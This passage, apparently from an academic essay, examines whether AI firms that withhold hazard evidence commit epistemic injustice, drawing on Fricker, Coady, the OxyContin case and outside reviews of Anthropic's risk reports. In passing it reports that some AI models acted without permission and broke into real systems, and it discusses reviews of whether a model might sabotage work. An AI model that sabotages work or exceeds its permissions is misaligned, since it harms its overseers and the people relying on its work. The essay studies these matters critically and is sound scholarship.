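The first condition rules out Wood's case, since there was not yet a concept to refuse. The second rules out concepts that a group keeps to itself. Fricker cites a radio interview in which the writer Alice Walker recalled growing up under segregation in the American South. Her parents taught their children to see white people as "very stunted", and discussed them as if they were the weather. This was a confident moral understanding, and there were good reasons to keep it private. White people who never heard it did not refuse it. (A hearer who takes care never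 to hear is less innocent, like David, Maitra's example of a man who avoids his black neighbours.)

A hearer's ability to use a concept depends on his authority as well as his intelligence. A constable might fully understand Joe's account of his stalker but have no box for it on his form, whereas his superiors could change the form. Third-order exclusion makes this condition harder to apply, because people who cannot see the limits of their outlook seem unable to use a concept that lies beyond them. The fairest reading is probably that a hearer is able to use a concept if he could learn it with an effort that could reasonably be expected of him. It is reasonable to expect more effort from hearers with more time, money and expertise.

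A refusal serves the hearer's position if he would lose something by accepting the concept. White Britons who spoke of accepting or rejecting immigrants kept the position of hosts who could decide, and they would have lost it by recognising the immigrants as fellow citizens. This condition is the hardest to establish, because a person can benefit from a refusal without refusing for that reason.

The last condition depends on who is refusing, because a gatekeeper who won't use a term can do much more damage than a stranger at dinner. Catala imagines a field whose top journals all consistently reject work that uses a certain method. Scholars who use it then cannot participate equally in shaping how the field understands its subject. She counts this as incidental contributory injustice, like the testimonial injustice that Fricker's prejudiced referees commit. Catala also warns that a narrow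 bias can act as a proxy for a wider one, as when academics who favour prestigious universities end up excluding women, non-white scholars and people from poorer families.

### Rejecting a concept for reasons

People often reject concepts for good reasons. A marginalised group can coin a confused or useless term, as anyone can, and a hearer who rejects such a term after thinking it through does not seem ignorant of anything.

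Goetze accepts this. He asks hearers to understand a dissenting concept before they criticise it, and to help spread it only if it turns out to be well formed. In one of his cases, Wendy Sanford, an upper-class Republican, blamed herself for her misery after her son's birth until a friend took her to a feminist meeting, where she learned about postpartum depression. Goetze imagines her explaining it to her husband, who says nothing about depression and retorts that "radical man-haters" have put ideas in her head. If he had found out what the concept meant and argued that her symptoms had another cause, he would not have been wilfully ignorant, even if he was wrong.

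A reasonable test is whether the hearer can explain the concept in terms its users would accept, and whether the hearer's objection addresses it. The test protects hearers too, because without it a critic could treat every rejection as proof that the hearer had failed to understand.

It does not settle every case, because a hearer's reasons may depend on the concepts in dispute. An editor who rejects a set of long interviews because the sample is small has given a reason, but that reason assumes that the purpose of research is to count things. *Wilful hermeneutical ignorance to the (qualified) rescue of knowledge-first* (2024) defends the view that wilfully ignorant belief is unjustified only because of factors outside the ignorant person's perspective. If that is right, a sincere and orderly argument is not a complete defence. Somebody also has to check whether the concept picks out anything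 real, perhaps by seeing whether the people who use it find cases that others miss. Dotson does not believe that anyone can do this from a neutral standpoint. She thinks that what lies outside one person's perspective is often just the perspective of other people, so the check has to involve them.

### Whether a company can be wilfully ignorant

It is not obvious that a company can be ignorant, let alone wilfully ignorant, because it has no experiences to misinterpret and its employees may disagree with one another.

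However, the charge does not require a firm to have a mind. Bartunek and Moch describe schemata as frames of reference that a whole organisation, or a group within it, shares. Fricker allows that the fault behind a suppression of knowledge could lie "exclusively in the collective". In Catala's example, the injustice is a pattern of rejections, which would remain even if new editors replaced all the current ones and applied the same criteria.

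Suppose a firm sorts complaints from users into a fixed list of harms. A missing category is only an oversight at first. It starts to look like wilful ignorance if outsiders have proposed and explained the category, someone with the authority to add it has received the proposal, and the firm either has no procedure for considering it or asks only whether it fits the existing list. Each employee may behave sensibly, but the firm fails to learn because of how their jobs fit together. A clerk files the complaints under "other", an analyst reports totals for the named categories, and an executive reads the report and sees no problem.

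Evidence that the refusal served the firm would have to come from comparison or records. For example, the firm might add categories within days when its own staff suggest them, or its minutes might show that managers feared what a count would reveal. An outsider without the minutes may be able to prove the other four conditions but not this one.

Dotson's three orders also apply to the firm's possible remedies. It could answer complaints faster and more fairly under the present list, or it could add the missing category. If the trouble lay in how the firm decides what counts as a harm, neither would help much, and the firm would have to give outsiders a regular part in drawing up the list, including the power to question the principles behind it. Goetze cites Elizabeth Anderson's argument for this kind of structural remedy, which compares individual virtue in the face of structural injustice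 to private charity in the face of mass poverty. Even if everyone at the firm listened attentively, it would still lose the complaints that its clerks file under "other".

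## The view that the public is denied its fair share of knowledge

A third view holds that people suffer an epistemic injustice if they get less evidence about hazards than they should, even if nobody has disbelieved them and they have all the concepts they need. This could apply to most users of AI products, who never complain to the firms that make them but may still want to know what the firms' tests found.

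### Coady's argument and Fricker's concession

Fricker mentioned this kind of injustice at the start of her 2007 book and set it aside. People can have too little information or education, just as they can have too little money or health care, and she thought it "incidental" that the first two have to do with knowledge.

The philosopher David Coady disagreed in *Two concepts of epistemic injustice* (2010). Irzık and Kurtulmuş, in *Distributive Epistemic Justice in Science*, report his argument that it is "not at all incidental" that information and education are epistemic goods. He held that an unfair distribution of them does not reduce to unfairness in anything else, and matters in much the same way as an unfair distribution of wealth. So a woman with a decent income and a good doctor could still suffer an injustice if others unfairly kept her from learning that her water was unsafe. Coady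 did not try to say which distributions are fair, and that is the main difficulty in applying his idea to AI firms.

Fricker later accepted the point, which is why her 2017 chapter allows for a distributive kind of epistemic injustice. She writes that its victims are wronged as epistemic subjects, so their case fits the general definition she gave in 2007. She does not think this kind is deeply different from the discriminatory kind, since discrimination often causes an unfair share of knowledge or results from one.

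Coady went further in *Epistemic injustice as distributive injustice* (2017), arguing that Fricker's original two kinds are also distributive. On his view, testimonial injustice is an unfair distribution of credibility, and hermeneutical injustice is unequal access to the making of shared meanings. Fricker had already explained her doubts about this in 2008. *Towards a Capabilities-Based Conception of Distributive Epistemic Justice*, by Mudd and Bobadilla, quotes her remark that patterns of distribution can reflect discrimination but come "after the fact". The jurors did give Tom Robinson too little credibility, but that description leaves out why they did so.

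### Epistemic rights and OxyContin

A person's share of something can be too small without anyone in particular being at fault, but a theory of rights has to specify who owes what to whom. Watson (2021), in *With the intent to defraud or mislead*, describes epistemic rights as rights concerning goods such as information, knowledge and truth. These rights give other people duties, and disregarding such a duty without justification violates the right.

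Her main example is the painkiller OxyContin. In 2007, an affiliate of its maker, Purdue Pharma, and three executives pleaded guilty to criminal misbranding and had to pay $634 million in fines. Purdue had told its sales staff to assure doctors that the risk of addiction was below 1%, which was false. It also promoted the pill as lasting twelve hours, although an early study in Puerto Rico, which it never published, had found that about half the patients needed another dose sooner.

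Watson counts the false claim, the misleading one and the unpublished study as separate violations, and adds some less obvious ones. Purdue had a duty to receive evidence, which it breached by failing to act on the Puerto Rican study and on warnings from doctors, regulators and its own sales force. It also had a duty to seek evidence, but it never tested the drug at shorter intervals because that would have undermined its selling point. It also abused its perceived authority. Doctors reasonably expected a large manufacturer to know its own product, and patients trusted their doctors, so a false belief could pass from a salesperson to a patient without either the doctor or the patient being careless.

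Suppose an AI firm sells a chatbot and says nothing about its safety. The firm has spread no falsehoods and made no misleading claims, but three of Watson's violations could still apply, because it can withhold results, ignore warnings and avoid running tests without making a public statement. Abuse of authority is a borderline case. Her examples involve a company telling people things, but if a firm regularly publishes bad results, customers may take its silence about a new product to mean that there were no bad results.

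Few firms are completely silent, and a selection of true findings can also mislead. Irzık and Kurtulmuş describe how the tobacco industry paid for research into other possible causes of cancer, then used it to argue that nobody had proved smoking was the cause. Such research can mislead the public even if every researcher involved is honest.

On Watson's theory, OpenAI may have violated users' epistemic rights in the Raine case no matter when it first ran its longer tests, by failing in a duty either to share the results or to seek them sooner. The date would affect only how much blame the firm deserves. A firm that tested competently and found nothing would be easier to defend, since Irzık and Kurtulmuş treat good-faith scientific errors as bad luck rather than injustice.

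All of this depends on whether the firm had a duty to disclose its results. That was easy to show for Purdue, because it was selling a drug using false claims and the unpublished study contradicted one of them. A silent firm has made no claim that its results could contradict, so someone who accuses it of violating epistemic rights has to explain why users are entitled to the results. Watson's definition does not settle which results users are entitled to.

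### Four rights and a few companies

Hantula, Vahti and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic rights in the age of artificial intelligence*, offer a list of entitlements. They wrote it as a memorandum for Sitra, a Finnish public fund, and adapted it from a framework by Hannu Nieminen, an emeritus professor of communication. The four rights are:

- **Access to information:** everyone should have equal access to relevant and truthful information about how companies develop AI and how people use it.
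- **Competence and skills:** everyone should have an equal opportunity to understand what AI makes possible and what problems it brings, and should be able to protect their own and society's interests on that basis.
- **Participation:** everyone should have an equal opportunity to influence public debate and decisions about the values, direction and effects of AI.
- **Freedom from coercion and undue influence:** everyone should be able to form opinions about AI without manipulation by those who hold the most power over knowledge.

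Hantula and colleagues argue that a few large technology companies hold this power. They point out that Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon control about two thirds of the world cloud computing market, and that by one 2023 estimate Amazon, Alphabet and Meta employed more than 33,000 AI specialists. Big companies have also traded computing power for access to smaller firms' research.

These figures show who has the means to learn about AI, which is not quite the same as who knows about its hazards. The view is supported more directly by the fact that companies that build AI into search engines and social networks constantly collect data on how people use it. This data is evidence of hazards when it records people in distress, and outsiders cannot recreate it with their own tests.

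The rights in the memorandum are broader than Watson's. She looks for someone who has disregarded a duty, whereas Hantula and colleagues also assign tasks to schools, the media and public authorities. If a school never teaches how chatbots work, its pupils may lack the competence that the second right promises, but that would not show that OpenAI or Google had wronged them. Hantula and colleagues call their framework a first attempt, and it works better as a list of aims than as a test of whether a firm has committed an injustice.

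### When the AI system itself restricts knowledge

*Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed, 2024) uses "access injustice" to mean unequal access to information and knowledge when generative AI itself helps cause the inequality, not corporate secrecy, as the name might suggest. Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed all held posts at Google DeepMind or Google Research when they wrote the paper. They cite an experiment in which Kazenwadel and Steinert asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, about deaths in particular airstrikes. The model gave lower average figures in Turkish than in Northern Kurdish for a strike on alleged Kurdish militants, and higher figures in Arabic than in Hebrew for Israeli airstrikes.

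A firm could publish every test result and still sell a model that gives Kurdish and Turkish speakers different facts, or it could hide all its results while its model treated every language equally well. Kay and colleagues also tie access injustice to bias or misrecognition based on identity, but a firm can keep a result from everyone without being biased against anyone. The two problems can still affect the same person. A mother who asks a chatbot in her own language whether it is safe for her son might get a worse answer than an English speaker would, and she would have no published tests to check it against.

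Kay and colleagues class access injustice as hermeneutical, but their airstrike example is about facts. Someone who receives the wrong death toll has all the concepts needed to understand the correct one, so Coady's distributive category fits the example better.

### What a fair share would be

Suppose a thirteen-year-old talks to a chatbot most evenings. The firm has tested it in short and long conversations and has records of how teenagers use it, but has published none of this. Her parents want to know whether to let her continue.

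Equality is the simplest standard. *Fairness in Knowing* (Medvecky, 2017) includes strict equality, in which everyone has the same amount, among the theories that could apply to knowledge. If the comparison covers only the public, the firm already meets this standard, because no parent has any of the knowledge. If it includes the firm, these parents should know as much as its safety engineers, which would take them years and probably not help their daughter much. The firm could also make everyone equal by deleting its records.

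Other egalitarian standards avoid these results. Irzık and Kurtulmuş ask for an equal opportunity to gain the knowledge that people need as individuals and citizens, and they allow specialists to know more when this benefits everyone. Medvecky also mentions John Rawls's theory of justice, which permits an inequality if it makes the worst-off people as well off as possible. On that theory, the firm might be justified in withholding the exact prompts that defeat its safeguards, because publishing them could endanger the most vulnerable children. It would find it much harder to justify hiding a failure rate that was merely embarrassing.

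A second standard is sufficiency, which requires that the parents know enough to protect their daughter. Mudd and Bobadilla defend a standard of this type, arguing that everyone should have the capabilities for "minimal epistemic agency", a basic ability to pursue knowledge, understanding and similar ends. They leave what counts as minimal to public debate. The parents would presumably need to know whether the chatbot becomes less safe in long conversations, how often this happens to children of her age, and which precautions work. They could not learn this from a bare score like the ones in OpenAI's system card addendum.

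Publication may not be enough to give everyone a fair share of knowledge. Mudd and Bobadilla stress that people differ in what they can do with the same resource. A parent who works nights and reads little English may learn nothing from a long system card, however honest it is. For this parent, a fair share might be a short warning in the app or a doctor who has read the card.

The public may set the minimum badly. Mudd and Bobadilla accept that debate in an unequal society is imperfect, but they think a standard of justice needs broad support and that debate is the best way to get it. With AI, people also have to decide how much they need to know about hazards they may never have heard of. Information does not always help people protect themselves, either. These parents can take away a phone, but they can do nothing if they learn that a model might help a stranger build a weapon. Officials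 need the evidence in that case, and Irzık and Kurtulmuş treat failure to produce the knowledge officials need as a separate, "secondary" form of distributive injustice.

The last standard is that people should get knowledge in proportion to the risk they bear. It seems fair that the parents of a girl who uses a chatbot every night should have a stronger claim to knowledge than an adult who uses one to plan holidays. But the parents may not know she is at high risk until they see the evidence. People at low risk need evidence too, at least so that they can stop worrying.

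This went wrong after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans. The US Environmental Protection Agency tested about 1,800 samples of soil and sediment for almost 200 contaminants, and residents depended on the results to decide whether they could safely go home. After a first round across the city, the agency concentrated on places with high levels of chemicals and on known waste sites, so poorer and disproportionately black neighbourhoods got more testing. Irzık and Kurtulmuş, who draw on research by Scott Frickel and colleagues, report that many residents of those neighbourhoods learned little they did not already know. People in other neighbourhoods learned too little to be confident of their safety, and some areas were not tested.

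Irzık and Kurtulmuş conclude that a fair distribution of testing would have let everyone work out whether it was safe to return. They call their general principle equal opportunity, but this conclusion is close to a sufficiency standard, which seems the best of the three for hazard evidence. Risk is still a good guide to what a firm should test first and whom it should warn first, but not to who may see a finished result, because one parent reading it doesn't prevent another from reading it.

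The New Orleans case also suggests that sharing existing evidence may not be enough. For 70% of the contaminants, the agency had no peer-reviewed studies of whether they caused cancer. Even if it had sampled every street, residents would not have known what some of the results meant. Likewise, if a firm has tested its chatbot only in short conversations, the parents of a girl who talks to it for hours need new tests of long conversations.

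### Whether this is just an ordinary injustice

The parents have too little information, but nobody has insulted them or doubted their word. For this reason, Hardwick argues in *Where's the Harm in It?* that Coady's reply to Fricker misses the point. She grants that information is an epistemic good, but argues that distributing it unfairly is the same injustice as distributing any other property unfairly.

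Hardwick then makes a similar argument against Fricker, using the example of a sexist employee who refuses to regard a woman as his superior because he thinks women cannot lead. He seems to wrong her in the same way as a prejudiced hearer wrongs a speaker, so it seems incidental that Fricker's victims are undervalued as knowers. If this is right, the objection counts against Fricker's original kind of epistemic injustice as much as Coady's.

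Hardwick's solution is to define an epistemic harm as restricted access to an exchange of knowledge. A student who cannot afford a textbook suffers one, and so do the parents. But she would not call either an epistemic injustice, because she reserves that term for cases where an audience's prejudice undermines someone as a knower.

Mudd and Bobadilla have a better answer. Being a knower involves not only telling other people things but also finding things out, weighing evidence and deciding whom to trust, which they call "epistemic retrieval". If others unfairly leave someone ignorant of a danger to her, she cannot do this properly, even if prejudice plays no part. This account fits the parents well, since they are trying to reach a judgement and the firm has the information they need, but it does not fit people who suffer because an official lacked evidence. Irzık and Kurtulmuş accept that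 their secondary form of injustice does not wrong individuals as knowers, but maintain that it contributes to injustice in a distinctly epistemic way.

The objection is still right that the parents have not been degraded as Tom Robinson was, and anyone who uses "epistemic injustice" for both cases should acknowledge this difference. If managers withheld the results because they thought mothers were too emotional to understand statistics, they would be making a prejudiced judgement about the parents as knowers, and the case would be much closer to Fricker's original concern.

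But calling the parents' case epistemic adds something to calling it unfair. People usually know when they are short of money, but parents who have never heard of a test cannot ask for its results. Compensation also cannot replace the information while their daughter is still using the chatbot.

A shortage of evidence can also make people seem less credible. In an example from Irzık and Kurtulmuş, doctors long based the criteria for a heart attack on symptoms typical of men. Because of stereotypes, some doctors dismissed what women told them. This kept useful information out of medical knowledge, and the gaps made doctors more likely to disbelieve other women. A mother who reports that a chatbot harmed her son could face the same disbelief while the firm keeps its tests unpublished.

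Other claims can outweigh a claim to a fair share of knowledge. Irzık and Kurtulmuş allow that establishing whether every neighbourhood in New Orleans was safe might have cost too much, but they think the residents left in doubt would then have been owed some compensation. Similarly, a firm with a good reason to keep a test result from parents might owe them something in its place, such as a plain warning without the dangerous details.

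## The view that corporate control of hazard information is largely justified

AI firms say they have good reasons for keeping some hazard evidence from the public. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to be open about how they manage the risks of their most capable models, except where publishing information would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They said they should still share those details with "trusted actors" such as their home governments. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, examines what this promise would require of a company about to train a new model.

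A defender of the firms would say it is roughly right for the public to get a summary, for trusted people to get the details, and for the firm to make the first decision about what each group sees, because it knows the material best. She does not have to defend every secret, only the claim that most of the secrecy is ordinary confidentiality, like that of hospitals and banks, and does not wrong anyone as a knower.

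### The reasons firms give

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, lists reasons why the company removes some passages from the risk reports it publishes. It may remove them to comply with the law or to protect intellectual property, public safety or people's privacy, and it does not rule out other reasons.

Public safety is the easiest of these reasons to understand. If a tester finds a prompt that gets a released model to explain how to make a nerve agent, anyone who reads the prompt can use it until the firm fixes the model. Details of a firm's computer security could also help a thief copy the model and run it without the firm's safeguards. Belfield suggests that firms should tell the public whether their security is good enough to meet their commitments, and tell only governments how it works.

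Trade secrets can account for more of the missing text. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) concerns a report on whether the model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage work in ways that lead to catastrophe. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, saw the full text. Anthropic removed five passages from the public version, four of them to protect intellectual property. It is hard to explain why a model behaves as it does without describing how the firm trained it, and a rival could copy the method. Belfield notes that competitors can learn about a company's costs and release plans even from the dates of a training run.

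Privacy matters most for usage data. Some of the best evidence about how chatbots affect people in distress is in conversations they thought were private. Publishing them might help other families, but most of the users never agreed to that.

Early findings can also be wrong. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that short deadlines for reporting incidents can produce "premature and unreliable reports" if they assume that the firm has already found the cause. The Forum is an industry body of Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The paper adds that if the definition of an incident is too broad, officials may receive so many reports that they miss the serious ones. Anthropic's early published finding on cases in which its models had broken into real systems turned out to be incomplete.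 The company had searched about 141,000 test records quickly so that it could disclose the results soon, and it missed a fourth incident, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

The Forum also argues that companies will share less if they expect sharing to bring fines, lawsuits or lost business. In March 2025 its members agreed to exchange information about weaknesses in their models, threats such as attempts to steal the models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. They may use what they learn only for safety and security. The Forum says the exchange led to concrete improvements at member firms in the first year, but it does not describe any. A defender could add that the information goes to the people who can act on it, since someone outside these firms, such as a parent, cannot repair a model.

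None of these reasons depends on a low opinion of outsiders, so on this point the defence agrees with the strict reading of Fricker. Defenders mainly disagree with the view that the public gets less than its fair share of knowledge. They reply that a fair share does not have to include everything.

### Why firms might deserve to be believed

The other half of the defence is that people who have tested a model know more about it than people who have not, so an official who believes them over an outsider may be judging their credibility accurately.

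METR's review gives this some support. Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions in private, and some of the answers changed METR's mind. For example, Anthropic had reported that the model refused less often than earlier models to help with AI safety research. METR objected that nobody had properly analysed why, then withdrew the objection when Anthropic explained the cause. It downgraded another objection from significant to minor. Someone who had read only the public report could reasonably have kept making both objections, and an official who trusted Anthropic's engineers on these points would have been right.

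Firms also hear from far more people than they can answer. Maitra argues that Fricker's account is too broad because hearers do not always owe speakers a correct judgement of their credibility. She imagines Zara, who has more news than she can read. Zara deletes an article because its author supports the Tea Party, an American right-wing movement she knows mainly from its offensive placards. The author is reliable on his subject. Zara has underrated him because of a stereotype she never tests, which seems to be enough for testimonial injustice on Fricker's account. Maitra thinks Zara may harm herself by missing a good source but does the author no injustice.

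An engineer at an AI firm is often in Zara's position. If he skips a blog post because he thinks activists exaggerate, he may be foolish without wronging the author.

Maitra thinks some hearers owe speakers more than this. Jurors take on a duty to judge witnesses properly when they agree to serve, and Herbert Greenleaf owes Marge a fair hearing because she is almost family. Another possible explanation is that Marge and Tom Robinson have a lot at stake, whereas whoever wrote the deleted article does not. Maitra leaves open which explanation is best. She adds that a juror who stopped listening to Robinson out of mere laziness would still wrong him.

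Each of these explanations applies to someone in the dispute about AI. A regulator's role is rather like a juror's, as is, to a lesser extent, the role of a firm that invites people to report safety problems. Paying customers have a relationship with the firm, and injured users have a lot at stake. Maitra's objection therefore excuses an engineer who skips a blog post, but not a complaints department that ignores a user's account of her injury.

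### The demand for evidence

Hummel's *Privilege Under Review* (2026) offers the firms a more general defence, although it is about AI in health care. Philosophers have warned that medical software may lead doctors to disbelieve their patients. Hummel finds the warning plausible, but he thinks that anyone who alleges epistemic injustice needs evidence that it has occurred, including evidence of prejudice. A doctor might defer to software only because people tend to trust machines too much, which is a different fault, or she might doubt a patient because he knows little about the question.

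Hummel also argues that an epistemic injustice need not settle what people should do. In medical ethics, justice is one of several principles to weigh, along with helping patients and avoiding harm, so people might accept some epistemic injustice for the sake of better care.

Hummel thinks critics can meet the demand for evidence in at least one case. NarxCare is software that scores patients' risk of misusing prescription drugs. Researchers compared one of its measures with a World Health Organization questionnaire and found that patients whose risk the measure overstated were more likely to report disability, poor health and severe pain. Hummel concludes that the score overrides relevant knowledge that patients and doctors have, and that this is an epistemic injustice.

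Claims against AI firms need evidence as well. If a firm ignored a professor's warning, its staff may just have been overloaded with email or trusted their own tests too much.

But the firm should have to meet the same standard. Hummel would let a medical tool overrule patients only if rigorous validation showed that it was more accurate than they were on a specific question. Likewise, a firm that wants people to believe it over a user should show that its tests predict what happens to users, which requires letting someone outside the firm see the tests.

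Hummel also warns that demanding evidence can itself be unjust if only certain kinds count. He mentions fibromyalgia, in which patients' complaints persist although standard tests find nothing. AI firms pose a simpler problem. An accused firm holds the messages and minutes, so a lack of proof is only weak evidence of its innocence.

Hummel's point about weighing principles applies less well to firms. Doctors and patients both want good care, even if they disagree about what it involves. When a firm weighs its trade secrets against a user's need for a warning, it is weighing its own interests against the user's.

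Hummel quotes David Coady's remark that when a powerless group is ignorant about some question, it may be just as well that its members get little credibility on it, even if their ignorance is unjust. A firm could similarly argue that outsiders who have not seen its test results deserve less belief. This may be true, but they have not seen the results because the firm withheld them. Coady's preferred solution is to separate the questions on which people are unjustly ignorant from the questions on which others unjustly disbelieve them. For example, a mother may not know how often a chatbot fails but still know what it told her son, because she has read the messages on his phone.

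Access to the tests does not make someone a good judge of them, either. METR criticised Anthropic for relying mainly on a small survey of its own employees to show how little Claude Opus 4.6 could do on its own. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July 2026 models was low, but after seeing extensive private data, it thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The firm's staff deserve extra credibility on what the tests found, but less on whether the results justify a launch, because they have an interest in the answer.

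### How far the reasons go

Security concerns rarely justify hiding a failure rate. Publishing Meta's 67% figure would not have shown anyone which prompts make the chatbot fail. OpenAI's lower score for long dialogues is a harder case, because attackers could infer from it that a long conversation can weaken a safeguard. But parents need that information too, and a determined attacker could discover it by talking to the chatbot for an evening.

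Commercial sensitivity is easier to stretch as a reason for secrecy. METR found that one of the four passages Anthropic had labelled as intellectual property contained none, although it agreed that the passage was commercially sensitive. Belfield reports that companies often call their training data commercially sensitive, while critics allege that openness could reveal copyrighted material and help people sue. Protecting an advantage over rivals is a respectable reason for secrecy, but avoiding lawsuits from people the firm has wronged is not. The Forum's point about liability has the same problem. Protecting companies that share early warnings with one another may be sensible, but an injured user needs the evidence because the firm may be liable to her.

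The Forum's agreement would not help her much anyway, because it mainly concerns attacks on models and large-scale harm. A chatbot whose safeguards weaken in long conversations with teenagers does not fit it well.

The privacy of a conversation belongs to the user, so a firm can hardly cite it as a reason to keep her own logs from her. A firm can also publish the number of conversations its systems flagged without publishing the conversations themselves. Early findings do need checking, but a firm can publish them after checking or publish them earlier with a caveat, as OpenAI did with its new mental health scores. Anthropic had missed an incident because of haste, and its staff found it while gathering records for METR, an outside group, to scrutinize.

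Outsiders can also inspect material that the public should not see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that many other industries have independent auditors who examine confidential information and publish conclusions people can rely on, and calls for the same in AI. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) accepts that outside assessments can help confirm safety claims "in appropriate contexts".

METR's review of the sabotage report is a small example that is fairly favourable to Anthropic. METR judged that publishing the five passages would disadvantage the company somewhat without adding much to the public's understanding of the risk, though it thought Anthropic could release part of one passage. The hidden material had little influence on METR's conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, similarly states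 that redacted information was unimportant to its conclusions except where it says otherwise. This is probably the best evidence that some corporate secrecy is harmless, and it is convincing because it comes from outside the firms. However, its independence has limits. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed a later METR review, although it removed nothing.

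Without such a check, a firm decides for itself what to keep secret. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomes Anthropic's risk reports but notes that they "still largely rely on self-reporting". Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and the redactions are significant. The chief executive, the officer responsible for the policy, the board and a trust that helps to oversee the company decide whether the redactions are significant. As safeguards, at least 200 employees see the full report and can object, and the trust can demand an outside review in other cases. But everyone involved except the outside reviewer belongs to Anthropic or its governance. Even if they are honest, they could find it easier to see the harm in publishing an embarrassing passage than in hiding it.

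### Withholding and hoarding

*On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 essay, tries to distinguish justified withholding from what it calls "safety hoarding", in which a firm withholds important safety research for commercial gain. The author is confident that leading firms leave some safety research unpublished but much less sure why, and describes parts of the essay as speculative.

The essay accepts several reasons for withholding research. Research may help other companies build more powerful models as well as safer ones. Publishing successful attacks on released models is dangerous, and a preliminary finding that people are likely to misread may need a short delay. Much other work probably stays inside firms for more mundane reasons, such as the time it takes to write a paper.

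A firm might hoard information because it wants to be known as the only safe one, or to be ahead of its rivals when regulation tightens. It might have found a safety measure that is too expensive to use and not want to be asked why it isn't using it. Or it might have found a problem it cannot solve. The essay reports that a former policy researcher at OpenAI said it was much harder there to publish a problem without a solution. But it also quotes Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, as saying that the company publishes most of its research relevant to existential risk.

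However, a firm may have both kinds of motive for withholding the same document. Suppose a firm finds that an inexpensive change to training would make its chatbot safer with distressed users but less popular, and it rejects the change. Publishing the finding might give rivals a useful technique, and it would also show customers that the firm had chosen popularity over safety. Outsiders cannot tell which concern led the firm to withhold the finding, and its managers may not be sure themselves. The essay therefore proposes that auditors inspect unpublished safety research under confidentiality agreements. It also cites a study of self-driving car companies, where some staff regarded safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. The study recommended tiered sharing, in which companies would share what is essential to safety but could keep design insights private.

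### A test for justified withholding

An auditor can decide whether a secret is justified without knowing the managers' motives. She can ask whether the firm has given a specific reason for withholding this particular material, and whether it has withheld no more than that reason requires. She can also ask whether someone independent can check both answers, and on what date the firm will reconsider. A firm that hoards information will find these conditions hard to meet even if it can offer a respectable reason.

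The date matters because most reasons for withholding information are temporary. A dangerous prompt stops being dangerous once no available model responds to it, and a finding is early only for a while. The essay on closed-door research cites a Financial Times report that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. The embargo at least had a definite length, though "strategic" is a vague reason for it.

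The table applies the test to four kinds of hazard evidence.

| Material | Reason to withhold it | What the firm should still publish | Who could check | When to reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts that defeat a safeguard | Attackers could use them | How often the safeguard fails | A government testing body | When the firm has fixed the flaw |
| Training details behind a test result | Rivals could copy them | The result and what it means for users | An auditor bound to confidentiality | After a fixed period, such as a year |
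| Conversations with users in distress | They are private | Counts and rates | A researcher bound by privacy rules | When a user asks for her own |
| A first, unconfirmed result | It may be wrong | A provisional warning, if the danger is serious | An evaluator with access to the data | On a date set when the result comes in |

As written, Anthropic's policy meets much of this test. The company aims to redact as little as possible, discloses that each redaction exists and tries to justify it briefly, though it admits that the justification will often be very general. When there is an outside review, the reviewer judges whether the redactions fairly balance the company's interests and the public's. But the policy's redaction rules set no date for reconsidering removed passages.

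The case for withholding Meta's 67% figure is weaker. Meta could have said that the product was unfinished, which is a fair reason to keep a result private while engineers work on the fault. But that would not justify keeping the result from an independent evaluator, or staying silent if the product went on sale with the same fault.

The test works only on material the checker knows about. Readers can see where a report has been redacted, but not where a firm has left out an entire evaluation. METR assessed the five passages Anthropic had removed, but did not assess whether each piece of information the company shared with it privately should have been in the report. An independent checker therefore needs a list of every evaluation the firm has run, including those it decided not to write up.

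## Whether firms hold evidence about hazards that the public lacks

Firms do hold evidence about hazards that the public lacks, and since the summer of 2026 outsiders have had a better idea of how much. The evaluator METR read internal versions of Anthropic's reports, OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of what their models had done without permission, and an Australian minister tabled emails in parliament about one of those incidents. But firms also hold records that nobody has read, and they cannot answer some questions about their own models.

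*Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* (Ezell and Bucknall, 2025) draws on the history of tobacco, drug and chemical companies to describe four ways a firm can keep people from understanding a risk. It can influence which research people do and how they do it. It can control who sees the results, even within the firm. It can affect how far people trust the evidence and how they interpret it. It can also avoid recognising the risk at all. Ezell and Bucknall write only that AI firms "may have incentives" to do these things. There is at least one AI case of each, though some are much more serious than others.

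### Influence on research and on trust in it

In 2020 Reuters reported that a senior manager at Google, while reviewing a paper on content recommendation systems, had told the company's scientists to "strike a positive tone". The manager added that they did not have to hide from the real problems. Google influenced how the scientists described a hazard, which is milder than stopping them from studying it. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020), which compares the technology industry's influence on universities with the tobacco industry's, cites the report.

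Employees of Meta have made the more serious accusation that the company suppresses research on child safety. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and Bergstrom, 2025) cites a news report of their claims from the same year. The claims concerned virtual reality, not chatbots, and Meta's critics have not proved them. If a company does stop a study before it starts, the company also lacks the result and a court has no document to order released, so this practice is the hardest of the four to detect.

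*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* criticises an article on AI policy that did not disclose that five of its seventeen authors had ties to for-profit companies. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and others had co-founded AI companies that regulation might affect. The omission matters for trust. Readers could still weigh the arguments, but many would have read them differently had they known that one author helped to run a company facing regulation. There is no sign that Meta asked for the omission, so this is weaker evidence of a corporate practice than Google's instruction.

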